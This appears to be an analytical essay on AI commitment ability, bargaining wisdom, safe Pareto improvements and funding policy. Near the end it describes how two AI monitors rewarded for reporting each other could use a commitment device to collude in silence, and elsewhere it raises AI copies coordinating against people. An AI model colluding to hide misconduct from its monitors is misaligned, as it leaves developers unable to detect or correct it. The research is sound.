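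DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each will accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the least they could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling game it is 1. If two sides can divide 100 in any way, the minimum is 0, because giving everything to one side is efficient. In the example with A and B, the guarantee would save both sides from −100, but it wouldn't ensure that they got the 10 and 20 from the milder struggle.

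The Center has also found a flaw in the published program. The program offers the minimum even to rivals that renegotiate more aggressively, which leaves them little to lose by doing so. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

More powerful methods can make the choice harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Token games with payments produced larger safe improvements than earlier methods, and produced them far more often. But payments tended to give the players more to disagree about, because the players could divide the gains in many ways. They agreed more easily when choosing new goals for their representatives, as in the 2022 model.

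### Why agents would start from the default

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. A proof that everyone does better than under some default strategy doesn't explain why agents would choose only between the default and its improved version. B could also demand 90 with the clause, or use a strategy unrelated to either program. Bob might prefer an agent that refuses all threats to one with a surrogate goal. The temptation to demand more is an example of this gap, because the clause is safe for any fixed demand but the demand may change.

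DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by starting from whatever strategies the agents would otherwise choose. They argue that if B prefers to demand 90, it should do so with a renegotiation clause. This approach doesn't favor any particular default, but it assumes that nobody punishes agents for having the clause.

Oesterheld has discussed splitting the decision into steps, so that an agent would first adopt a surrogate goal and only then decide what to demand and which threats to resist. Since it would already care about the surrogate threats its demands might provoke, it would have no reason to demand more than before. An agent that commits to its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may lose this option.

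### The commitment ability these methods require

All these methods rely on credible commitments. Bob has to convince Alice that his agent will sometimes give in to a harmless threat, even though he would rather it refused. Renegotiation programs need conditional commitments that others can read, and such commitments could equally support Row's demand for the 45% deal.

In Fearon's $100 dispute, fighting was worth $30 to each side on average, and tossing a coin for the money would be worth $50. But the loser of the toss would get nothing and could still start the fight, so a commitment device would have to impose a penalty of more than $30 to hold the loser to the result. A device that could impose this penalty for breaking a commitment made by one party alone could also make a threat credible if carrying it out would cost the threatener less than $30.

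Some of these methods require a less dangerous form of commitment ability than others. A surrogate goal requires outsiders to understand how an agent makes decisions, whereas a token game only requires them to check afterwards whether the players followed the contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore suggest that courts or the players' reputations could enforce it. The contract also takes effect only if all the players agree, so a platform could enforce token games without letting any party bind itself alone.

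Such a platform could make existing threats less harmful without creating new ones. Suppose an extortionist has already posted a bond elsewhere. The extortionist and the property owner could sign a contract under which the extortionist burns 2 instead of destroying the property if the owner refuses to pay, provided that whoever holds the bond accepts this as carrying out the threat. Without the bond, the owner could safely refuse to pay and would have no reason to sign.

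## Commitment ability before or after bargaining wisdom

A safe Pareto improvement helps an agent only if the agent thinks of it before binding itself to something harsher, so the agent needs judgement as well as a commitment device. Bargaining wisdom is the skill of judging which commitments to make, when to make them, and which to leave open. It includes predicting what others will accept, noticing that they may have a different idea of fairness, and knowing which options will be worth having later. It also includes a realistic view of how often one gets these things wrong.

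The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's story had all the commitment ability they needed but very little bargaining wisdom. Each bound itself to punish unfair demands without considering whether others might define fairness differently. If researchers can influence which of these abilities AI systems acquire first, they have to decide which one to advance first.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an agent is dividing 100 with a rival and can lock in a demand for 60 today. It doesn't understand the rival well, so there is a 30% chance that the rival will reject the demand and both will get nothing. Locking in today is therefore worth 42 on average. If the agent studies the rival first, it can get 60 without that risk, unless the rival uses the time to lock in 60 for itself and leaves the agent with 40. If the rival does this with probability q, waiting is worth 60 − 20q on average, which is more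 than 42 as long as q is below 90%.

More generally, if locking in now fails with probability e, waiting is better as long as q is below 3e.

| Chance that locking in now fails | Locking in now is worth | Waiting is better unless pre-emption is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 90% |
| 10% | 54 | 30% |
| 5% | 57 | 15% |

An agent with poor judgement thus has good reason to wait, provided it knows its judgement is poor. If it believes its error rate is 5% when it is really 30%, and pre-emption is 50% likely, it will lock in and get 42 on average instead of 50.

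But better judgement doesn't always make bargaining safer. At the same 50% chance of pre-emption, an agent waits if it knows its error rate is 30%, and in this example no deal fails. If training cuts the error rate to 5%, the agent commits at once and one deal in twenty fails. The agent gains 7 on average, but its rival loses 12.

The threshold also depends on how much commitment devices let the rival lock in. If the rival could lock in 90 and leave the agent with 10, an agent with a 30% error rate should wait only if the rival is less than 36% likely to pre-empt it. Milder failure also weakens the case for waiting. If each side got 30 from a failed deal, the threshold would be 45%.

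### Mistakes that later systems inherit

The case for developing wisdom first is that some commitments can't be corrected. Suppose the agent's demand follows from a general rule that it will apply in ten similar disputes, and there is a 30% chance that rivals will never accept the rule. If nobody pre-empts it, an agent that can't change the rule expects 420 in total. One that can correct the rule after the first refusal expects 582, because it loses only one deal to a bad rule. But if the first refusal leads to a war, the agent may never get to use the corrected rule.

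Developers can make such mistakes for systems that don't exist yet, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls lock-out. An early system or its developers may remove a later system's ability to use a safe Pareto improvement. A strict ban on changing its values might do this. Lock-out can also happen when the later system keeps that ability but other parties no longer have a reason to take part, perhaps because they think the prospect of a milder conflict has led the system to demand more. The Center hopes to compile a checklist of simple risk factors for developers and AI systems to consult, and suggests putting good explanations of these methods in training data.

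Attitudes to decision theory could be passed on in a similar way. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. It therefore gives in to a demand that the other side has irrevocably committed to, since refusing can't undo the commitment. An updateless agent might refuse. The Center holds that such attitudes don't correct themselves. An agent can learn that a chess strategy is bad by losing games, but each decision theory has its own standard for what counts as a mistake, so an agent may never find evidence against the one it has. The Center wants to know how much the attitudes of early systems will shape those of their successors.

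Training can shift these attitudes by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes training Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and its partner lost 1. Training compared 16 attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Whatever the other copy did, defecting scored 1 more than cooperating, so training favoured defection, even though copies that all defect do worse than copies that all cooperate.

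After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory in abstract discussion. The researchers also gave it 130 benchmark questions that compare causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what its copy will do. Kimi switched from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one on 24 questions, and switched the other way on two.

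The researchers chose a setting that would make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. They add that developers might easily override it by training for the attitudes they want. More capable models have also tended in the opposite direction. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, which generally favours cooperating with copies, in all 100 answers. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* cites a 2024 paper which found that more capable models more often reject causal decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about facing an accurate predictor.

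None of these results measures bargaining skill. Readers of the Kimi note even disagreed about which attitude is safer, since AI systems that readily cooperate with their copies might also coordinate against people.

### How well models judge commitments

There is little direct evidence about models' bargaining wisdom. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from what it describes as anecdotal evidence, that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial context. Safe Pareto improvements are also obscure, and many human negotiators would struggle with them, so a model could reason badly about them and still avoid locking in a reckless demand.

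The Center plans to test more systematically for several kinds of failure. A model might recommend a commitment that rules out a safer alternative, misunderstand the alternative when someone explains it, or be overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. It might also commit in a high-stakes situation without gathering relevant information, despite having the time and tools to do so. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance on running these tests and on what should count as an unambiguous failure.

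The tests for overconfidence and hasty commitment seem the most useful, because the waiting example depends on whether an agent knows its own error rate. These tests would also apply to agents that are unfamiliar with safe Pareto improvements.

CoopEval provides some indirect evidence. In its Public Goods game, the models mostly proposed sensible contracts, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly under them. But the rules stated every player's payoffs, so the models didn't have to work out what the others wanted or considered fair, which is much of bargaining wisdom.

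Improving this skill also has risks. An agent that can predict exactly what others will accept can demand exactly that much, as Row does with the 45% deal. The Center is building a benchmark of how well models do research on safe Pareto improvements. It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, partly because better general conceptual reasoning could be dual-use.

### Commitments that can't wait

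Conflicts may break out before the parties have learned to bargain wisely. In the earlier example of a rising power, the declining state attacks in the first period, so a commitment device that becomes available in the second is too late. Waiting can also prevent a deal that depends on neither side knowing who will come out ahead, because they may find out in the meantime.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example set just before a period of explosive AI progress. The United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore much prefer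 the agreement, but once one side has won, it has little reason to share.

The two countries don't have to sign immediately. On the same assumptions, a country with an 80% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 1,600 units and would still accept an even split. It would refuse that split only once its chance rose above about 92%, and even then both sides would prefer some less equal division to the gamble. They could therefore take some time to study the terms before signing, provided the odds didn't shift too suddenly.

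The commitment device has to be ready early, because whichever side pulls ahead will be tempted to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that each country could install AI-controlled systems able to damage that country if it defected, and let the other country inspect them. It concedes that such mechanisms would be relatively untested. A faulty system could cause the damage even if nobody had defected.

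Some protective commitments may also work only if they are made first. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is arguably true of surrogate goals, and that safe Pareto improvements may be harder to arrange once one side has moved. Training models to avoid hasty commitments could therefore delay useful ones, which is partly why the Center focuses on narrow, clear-cut failures.

Agents may also need commitment devices to learn how to use them. They could practise on thousands of small contracts with capped losses, and learn from each refusal. But what they learned might not apply to rare, large disputes. A trader may do well by opening with tough demands that occasionally lose a sale, but the same habit could be terrible for an agent negotiating a treaty. The need for practice therefore supports giving agents weak devices early, but not strong ones.

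### Whether advanced AI would work it out unaided

Perhaps nobody needs to plan the order, because AI systems capable of making dangerous commitments will also be capable of making good ones. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* supports this view with a proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which it summarises as showing that agents that are transparent enough to each other have their own incentives to avoid catastrophic failures. Agents that can bind themselves permanently also have more reason to be cautious than people, who can usually break an oath. The Center itself expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but argues that this isn't overwhelmingly likely and that the stakes justify making it more likely.

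This view's weakness is its timing. The first systems to make binding commitments may be much less capable than the later systems bound by them, and developers may make some of the commitments for those first systems. Skill at other tasks may not carry over to bargaining either, since the Center thinks it unclear whether ordinary progress will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

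Even careful reasoning about commitments can go wrong. On April 13, 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gave its proposed solution a 75% chance of working, and three days later it reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI system that had irrevocably adopted the policy on April 13 could not have abandoned it once the flaw was found.

Commercial pressure might correct some errors. One reader of the Kimi note argued that AI companies have huge incentives to make their systems coordinate well, at least with each other. Another replied that these incentives don't extend to sensible thinking about decision theory in general. Companies will probably notice if their agents waste money in disputes over everyday tasks, but they would get no such warning about how an agent would behave in an unprecedented standoff.

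It therefore seems reasonable to leave much of the theory of bargaining to later systems, which may be better at it. But this works only if early systems and their developers don't make the decisions first.

### Committing to a procedure

An agent can also commit partially. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, distinguishes committing to a complete bargaining strategy from committing to limits on a strategy to be chosen later. For example, an agent might hand its future bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, or its developers might publish a rule that it must bargain impartially. The agent could then spend more time learning about the other side before settling on a demand.

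Suppose the agent in the waiting example commits today never to accept less than 50 and leaves everything else open. A rival that sees this before committing gains nothing by locking in 60, so the agent can wait more safely. But if the rival has already locked in 60, both get nothing. By setting the floor at 50, the agent is also assuming that an even split is fair. In the earlier dispute over computing power, B's floor of 50 would clash with A's claim to 67. An agent could avoid naming a number by committing to accept a neutral arbitrator's decision, but the two sides would still have to agree on the arbitrator.

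The post also considers an agent, Alice, who wants to use a sophisticated strategy but can't yet make it credible. Until she can, she might refuse to learn about her rival's commitments, so that he gains nothing by rushing to commit to a high demand. The danger, as with any such refusal, is that he may also refuse to learn about hers.

Forethought proposes safeguards for people and governments that make early deals. One is a cap on how much anyone can stake, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Another is a clause that voids a deal if an agreed future AI model concludes that it was poorly conceived. The model would have to distinguish errors of judgement from regret, since whoever loses a fair gamble will want to cancel it. Deals can also expire or come up for review, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty could after 30 years. But a known expiry date may lead each side to race for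 the stronger position before talks reopen.

### Open-minded commitment

An agent could instead keep its commitment but let later insight change what the commitment requires. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan whatever it later thinks of, while an open-minded agent from then on follows the plan it should have chosen at the start, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now.

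Their example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver can predict what Alice will do. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She commits to driving straight whatever happens, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve. But the other driver drives straight too, and she realizes only then that some drivers never swerve.

Alice now asks how likely she should have thought such a driver was at the outset. If the probability was c, always driving straight was worth −10c on average. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight was worth −1, because even an ordinary driver would foresee it and go straight. The second policy is better if c is above 10%. Alice therefore swerves if she decides that c should have been 20%, but keeps going if she decides on 5%, even though she now expects a crash. Open-minded commitment thus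 allows backing down in far fewer cases than a policy of backing down whenever a commitment turns out badly.

The open-minded rule can still be exploited. An ordinary driver who knows that Alice would settle on 20% can drive straight to make her think of drivers who never swerve. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid this kind of exploitation and also always follow the plan that looks best given what the agent has learned. They prefer the open-minded rule despite this weakness, because a closed-minded agent may stick to a plan that leaves out something vital.

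An open-minded agent may still have reasons to close its mind and adopt a fixed policy. It may fear that it will later acquire beliefs it wouldn't now endorse. A fixed policy also takes less computation and may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. If rivals can verify only crude commitments, agents will be under pressure to make crude ones. Better ways of verifying complicated policies would ease that pressure, so this part of commitment ability may need to come early for bargaining wisdom to be of much use.

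## Whether deliberate promotion does net good

Even if some commitment tools need to come early, a funder could leave other people to build them. The case for paying to advance commitment ability in general rests on four claims:

1. Large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off.
2. Gains in coercive skill mostly cancel out when everybody has them.
3. The ability to commit will be widely shared.
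4. Promotion changes the outcome, because the ability would otherwise arrive later or in a worse form.

Dafoe and colleagues defend the claims about cooperative and coercive skill as part of their "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". The hypothesis applies only if cooperative competence is widely shared, and they don't predict that it will be.

### Whether cooperative skill makes people better off

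Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so any harm from it falls on outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that when many groups get better at cooperating, the gains to insiders will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. They call this an important open question whose answer depends on the society and the kind of cooperative skill.

The definition supports the case for promoting cooperation more than the case for promoting commitment. An extortionist can use a bond to make a threat credible, which benefits only the extortionist, so the argument covers only the cooperative uses of commitment ability.

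Even those can do more harm than good. In the earlier cartel example, two competing firms sell 40 units at a price of 20, while a cartel sells 30 units at 30. The cartel raises the firms' combined earnings by 100, from 800 to 900. Customers pay 10 more for each of the 30 units they still buy and lose another 50 in benefits from the 10 units they give up, for a total loss of 350.

Sharing the ability more widely could reverse this. If the customers could bind themselves to a joint payment, they could offer the firms 150 to keep competing, and both sides would do better than under the cartel. AI agents might organise thousands of customers cheaply through assurance contracts. But firms that had never planned a cartel could then threaten to form one and demand up to 350 to refrain.

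Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and states, which suggests to them that large cooperative structures outdo small, competing ones. This is better evidence that large groups outcompete small ones than that their members live well. Many states grew by conquest, and Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions.

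### Whether coercive skill cancels out

Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, as gains in chess skill do when both players train hard, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They say the argument fits best where coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another.

The bond example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose two agents each own a property worth 15, and both can post bonds. They make one trade, which creates 9, and each threatens once to destroy the other's property unless the other pays 10. If both pay, the payments cancel and the agents keep the 9 from the trade. But each refusal destroys 15 and costs the threatener 2.

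| Share of threats refused | Average return on making a threat | Combined result for the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 | −8 |

Without bonds, the agents would neither trade nor threaten, and would get 0. Bonds therefore leave them worse off once they refuse more than about 26% of threats. But making a threat stays profitable until the refusal rate reaches 83%, so both may keep making threats even when bonds leave them worse off.

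The ratio of trades to threats also matters. If the agents made ten trades for each pair of threats, the trades would create 90 units of value, while the threats could destroy at most 34. Trades far outnumber threats in everyday commerce, so the ability to commit probably does good on balance there. In a military crisis, one failed threat could destroy more than many trades create. Agents can also incur losses without any threat, as when two of them commit to incompatible demands.

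Dafoe and colleagues extend their argument to destructive skills by pointing to nuclear weapons. The world has not seen more destruction since these weapons were invented, they argue, because leaders who have them have greatly moderated their aggression towards each other. But the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was small. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since then, the chance of avoiding one until now would still have been 46%.

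Nuclear weapons are also a poor example of a widely shared ability. Only nine states have them, and most governments have signed a treaty meant to stop others from getting them. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to retaliate against. Hammond and colleagues note that people can deploy AI agents remotely and easily create or destroy them, so the victim of an automated threat may not know whom to punish.

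### If only some can commit

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and only one can lock in a demand of 90. It gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both can commit this way, each expects 18, as in the earlier race to commit. Giving the second agent the ability to commit raises its expected payoff by 8 but reduces the expected total from 100 to 36. Wide access to commitment can therefore make the outcome more equal but much more wasteful.

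Withholding the device from the weaker agent isn't a good remedy, because that agent also needs to be able to commit to make its refusals believable. Hammond and colleagues note that the power to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens whoever has it. A firm or government that had sole access to a device would therefore have good reason to keep others from getting it.

Access to the same device doesn't guarantee equal benefits either. Under the contracts in CoopEval, for example, Gemini 3 Flash gained far more than GPT-4o. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents could harm people less able to use the technology. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise access to AI to prevent such inequality. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, which lists what its 2026 funding call excludes, treats unequal access to capable agents as a separate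 research agenda.

A different danger comes from misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its course that such a system would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. It sees this as a good reason to be very careful about advancing AI's ability to influence others before researchers are confident they can align AI.

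Commitment could also weaken the methods that developers use to control AI. Many of these methods use one AI system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that collusion between the two would undermine them. Suppose developers reward two systems for reporting each other's misconduct, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each system does better by reporting, whether or not the other reports, so both report and receive a payoff of 1. A device that enforced an agreement to stay silent would give each system 2, and the developers would not learn about the misconduct.

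### What companies are building anyway

Companies are already building much of what agents need to make ordinary promises. Google and a number of large enterprises are developing the A2A protocol, which lets agents from different organisations communicate. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy. The mandate gives a seller proof that the user authorised the purchase. Agents can also use existing escrow services and smart contracts.

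Identity tools are less complete. A bank or other service that requires a login can already link an agent's actions to a user's account. Chan and colleagues found no comparable system in 2025 for dealings between agents. Some services also identify their users only by a pseudonym, which is little help to a victim who wants to sue.

These tools mainly secure payment and delivery. They don't bind an AI system to forget a secret or a government to keep a treaty. Chan and colleagues leave open whether private firms will supply enough commitment devices, and note that scandals may have made consumers distrust blockchains. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build communication protocols, which make agents more useful and so bring in revenue, but to build too few tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

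When companies would eventually supply a commitment tool anyway, funding it does less good and less harm. Suppose companies would offer a particular escrow service for agents in 2029, and a grant brings it forward to 2028. The grant then adds only one year of the trades and threats that the service secures. A funder who discounts later threats because they would have happened anyway should discount later trades for the same reason.

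A funder may have more influence over how these tools are designed than over whether they arrive. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure*, which describes one area of its 2026 funding call, protocols such as A2A are spreading quickly but tend to be designed for usefulness over security. They become harder to replace as more people rely on them. The Foundation therefore pays researchers to test and strengthen existing protocols instead of building competing ones. A safeguard that becomes part of a widely used protocol could affect how agents deal with each other for many years.

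The call also asks applicants to identify a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Protecting outsiders is a good candidate for such a problem, because neither the buyer nor the seller of an escrow service has much reason to pay for it. Supporting agreements between governments is another, because companies would have few customers.

### Options for funders and laboratories

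Promoting commitment ability in general looks hard to justify. Companies already have reason to supply the tools for ordinary trade, and much of what they leave out would be as useful for threats as for bargains. The Foundation's call excludes work that mainly aims to make agents more capable, even at cooperation, without a clear safety motivation. It also excludes proposals that apply standard commitment tools to AI agents without addressing what is new about these agents, such as how easily people can copy them.

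These exclusions fit the general policy of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which favours abilities that improve welfare in many settings over those that can also be used to cause harm. Dafoe and Clifton, whose 2020 documents began the dispute, are listed as trustees of the foundation.

Funders could instead promote selected commitment devices. The Foundation is especially interested in commitments that depend on each other, revocation that others can verify, and limits on the powers an agent passes to its delegates. It also wants defences against threats and malicious delegates. Verifiable revocation could prevent some deadlocks, and limiting delegates' powers would reduce the damage from a bad commitment. But mutually conditional commitments can also enforce very lopsided deals, such as Row's 45% deal, so they need further restriction.

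The same part of the call covers ways for agents to commit without a third party enforcing the commitment, for example by delegating to a program that others can inspect. This could help where no court or escrow company is available. It would also remove the operator who might refuse to support a threat, so it seems riskier than work on escrow.

The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on a narrower set of devices, safe Pareto improvements, in one of its two main research programmes. It hopes to persuade technical staff at AI companies to keep these improvements available to future systems when doing so takes little effort. It considers this less controversial than asking companies to prioritise implementing them. It also sees no clear reason for a misaligned AI to sabotage the research, since a safe Pareto improvement should benefit every party.

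Researchers could also study commitment without advancing it. Hammond and colleagues recommend demonstrating the risks and benefits, and studying whether technical and legal safeguards are feasible, while agents with strong commitment powers are still uncommon. The Center's tests for hasty commitments fit this approach. But a realistic test of how well agents bargain with commitments can also serve as a training environment. A laboratory that found a very effective threat would have to consider whether publishing it would help extortionists more than their potential victims.

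Governments and companies could also limit commitments by domain. Hammond and colleagues recommend specifying where AI systems may make commitments and of what kinds, and keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions. Such rules could allow automatic escrow for online purchases while forbidding automatic nuclear retaliation. But giving a person a veto doesn't ensure that they will use it. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Limits are also hard to enforce across national borders and on open-source agents, which anyone can run.

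### Reputation and liability

Hammond and colleagues also recommend building trust through reputation and legal rules, which may be harder to misuse than commitment devices. An agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats, but only if it accepts the losses from doing so and escapes punishment. This would discourage threats that are ruinous to carry out more than threats like the extortionist's, who loses only 2 by following through. Reputation also raised cooperation much less than contracts did in CoopEval.

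In the bond example, lowering a cap on bonds would block the trade before it blocked the threat. Liability, unlike a cap alone, can raise the bond that the threat requires. Suppose an extortionist who destroys the property has to pay the owner 15 in damages with probability s. Carrying out the threat then costs the extortionist 2 + 15s on average, and the bond has to exceed that amount.

| Chance of paying damages | Bond the seller needs | Bond the extortionist needs |
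|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 6 | more than 2 |
| 20% | more than 6 | more than 5 |
| 50% | more than 6 | more than 9.5 |

If the chance of paying damages is above 4 in 15, or about 27%, the threat needs a larger bond than the trade. With a 50% chance, a cap of 8 on bonds would allow the trade and stop the threat. Nobody has to judge in advance which commitments are threats, because a court can assess the damage afterwards.

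This works only if the victim can find the extortionist and the extortionist can pay. It therefore depends on what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The link could stay private, with an intermediary revealing it only when a court requires it. Chan and colleagues take no position on which tools should come first. They note that identity binding can support cooperation as well as help address harm, and that developers could delay tools for abilities that agents don't yet have.

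The law isn't ready for all such cases. Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and user of an agent may both escape liability if they didn't intend the harm and couldn't reasonably have expected it. When several agents cause harm together, courts could use joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties. But courts can't easily collect damages from a foreign government, and damages couldn't make up for a nuclear war.
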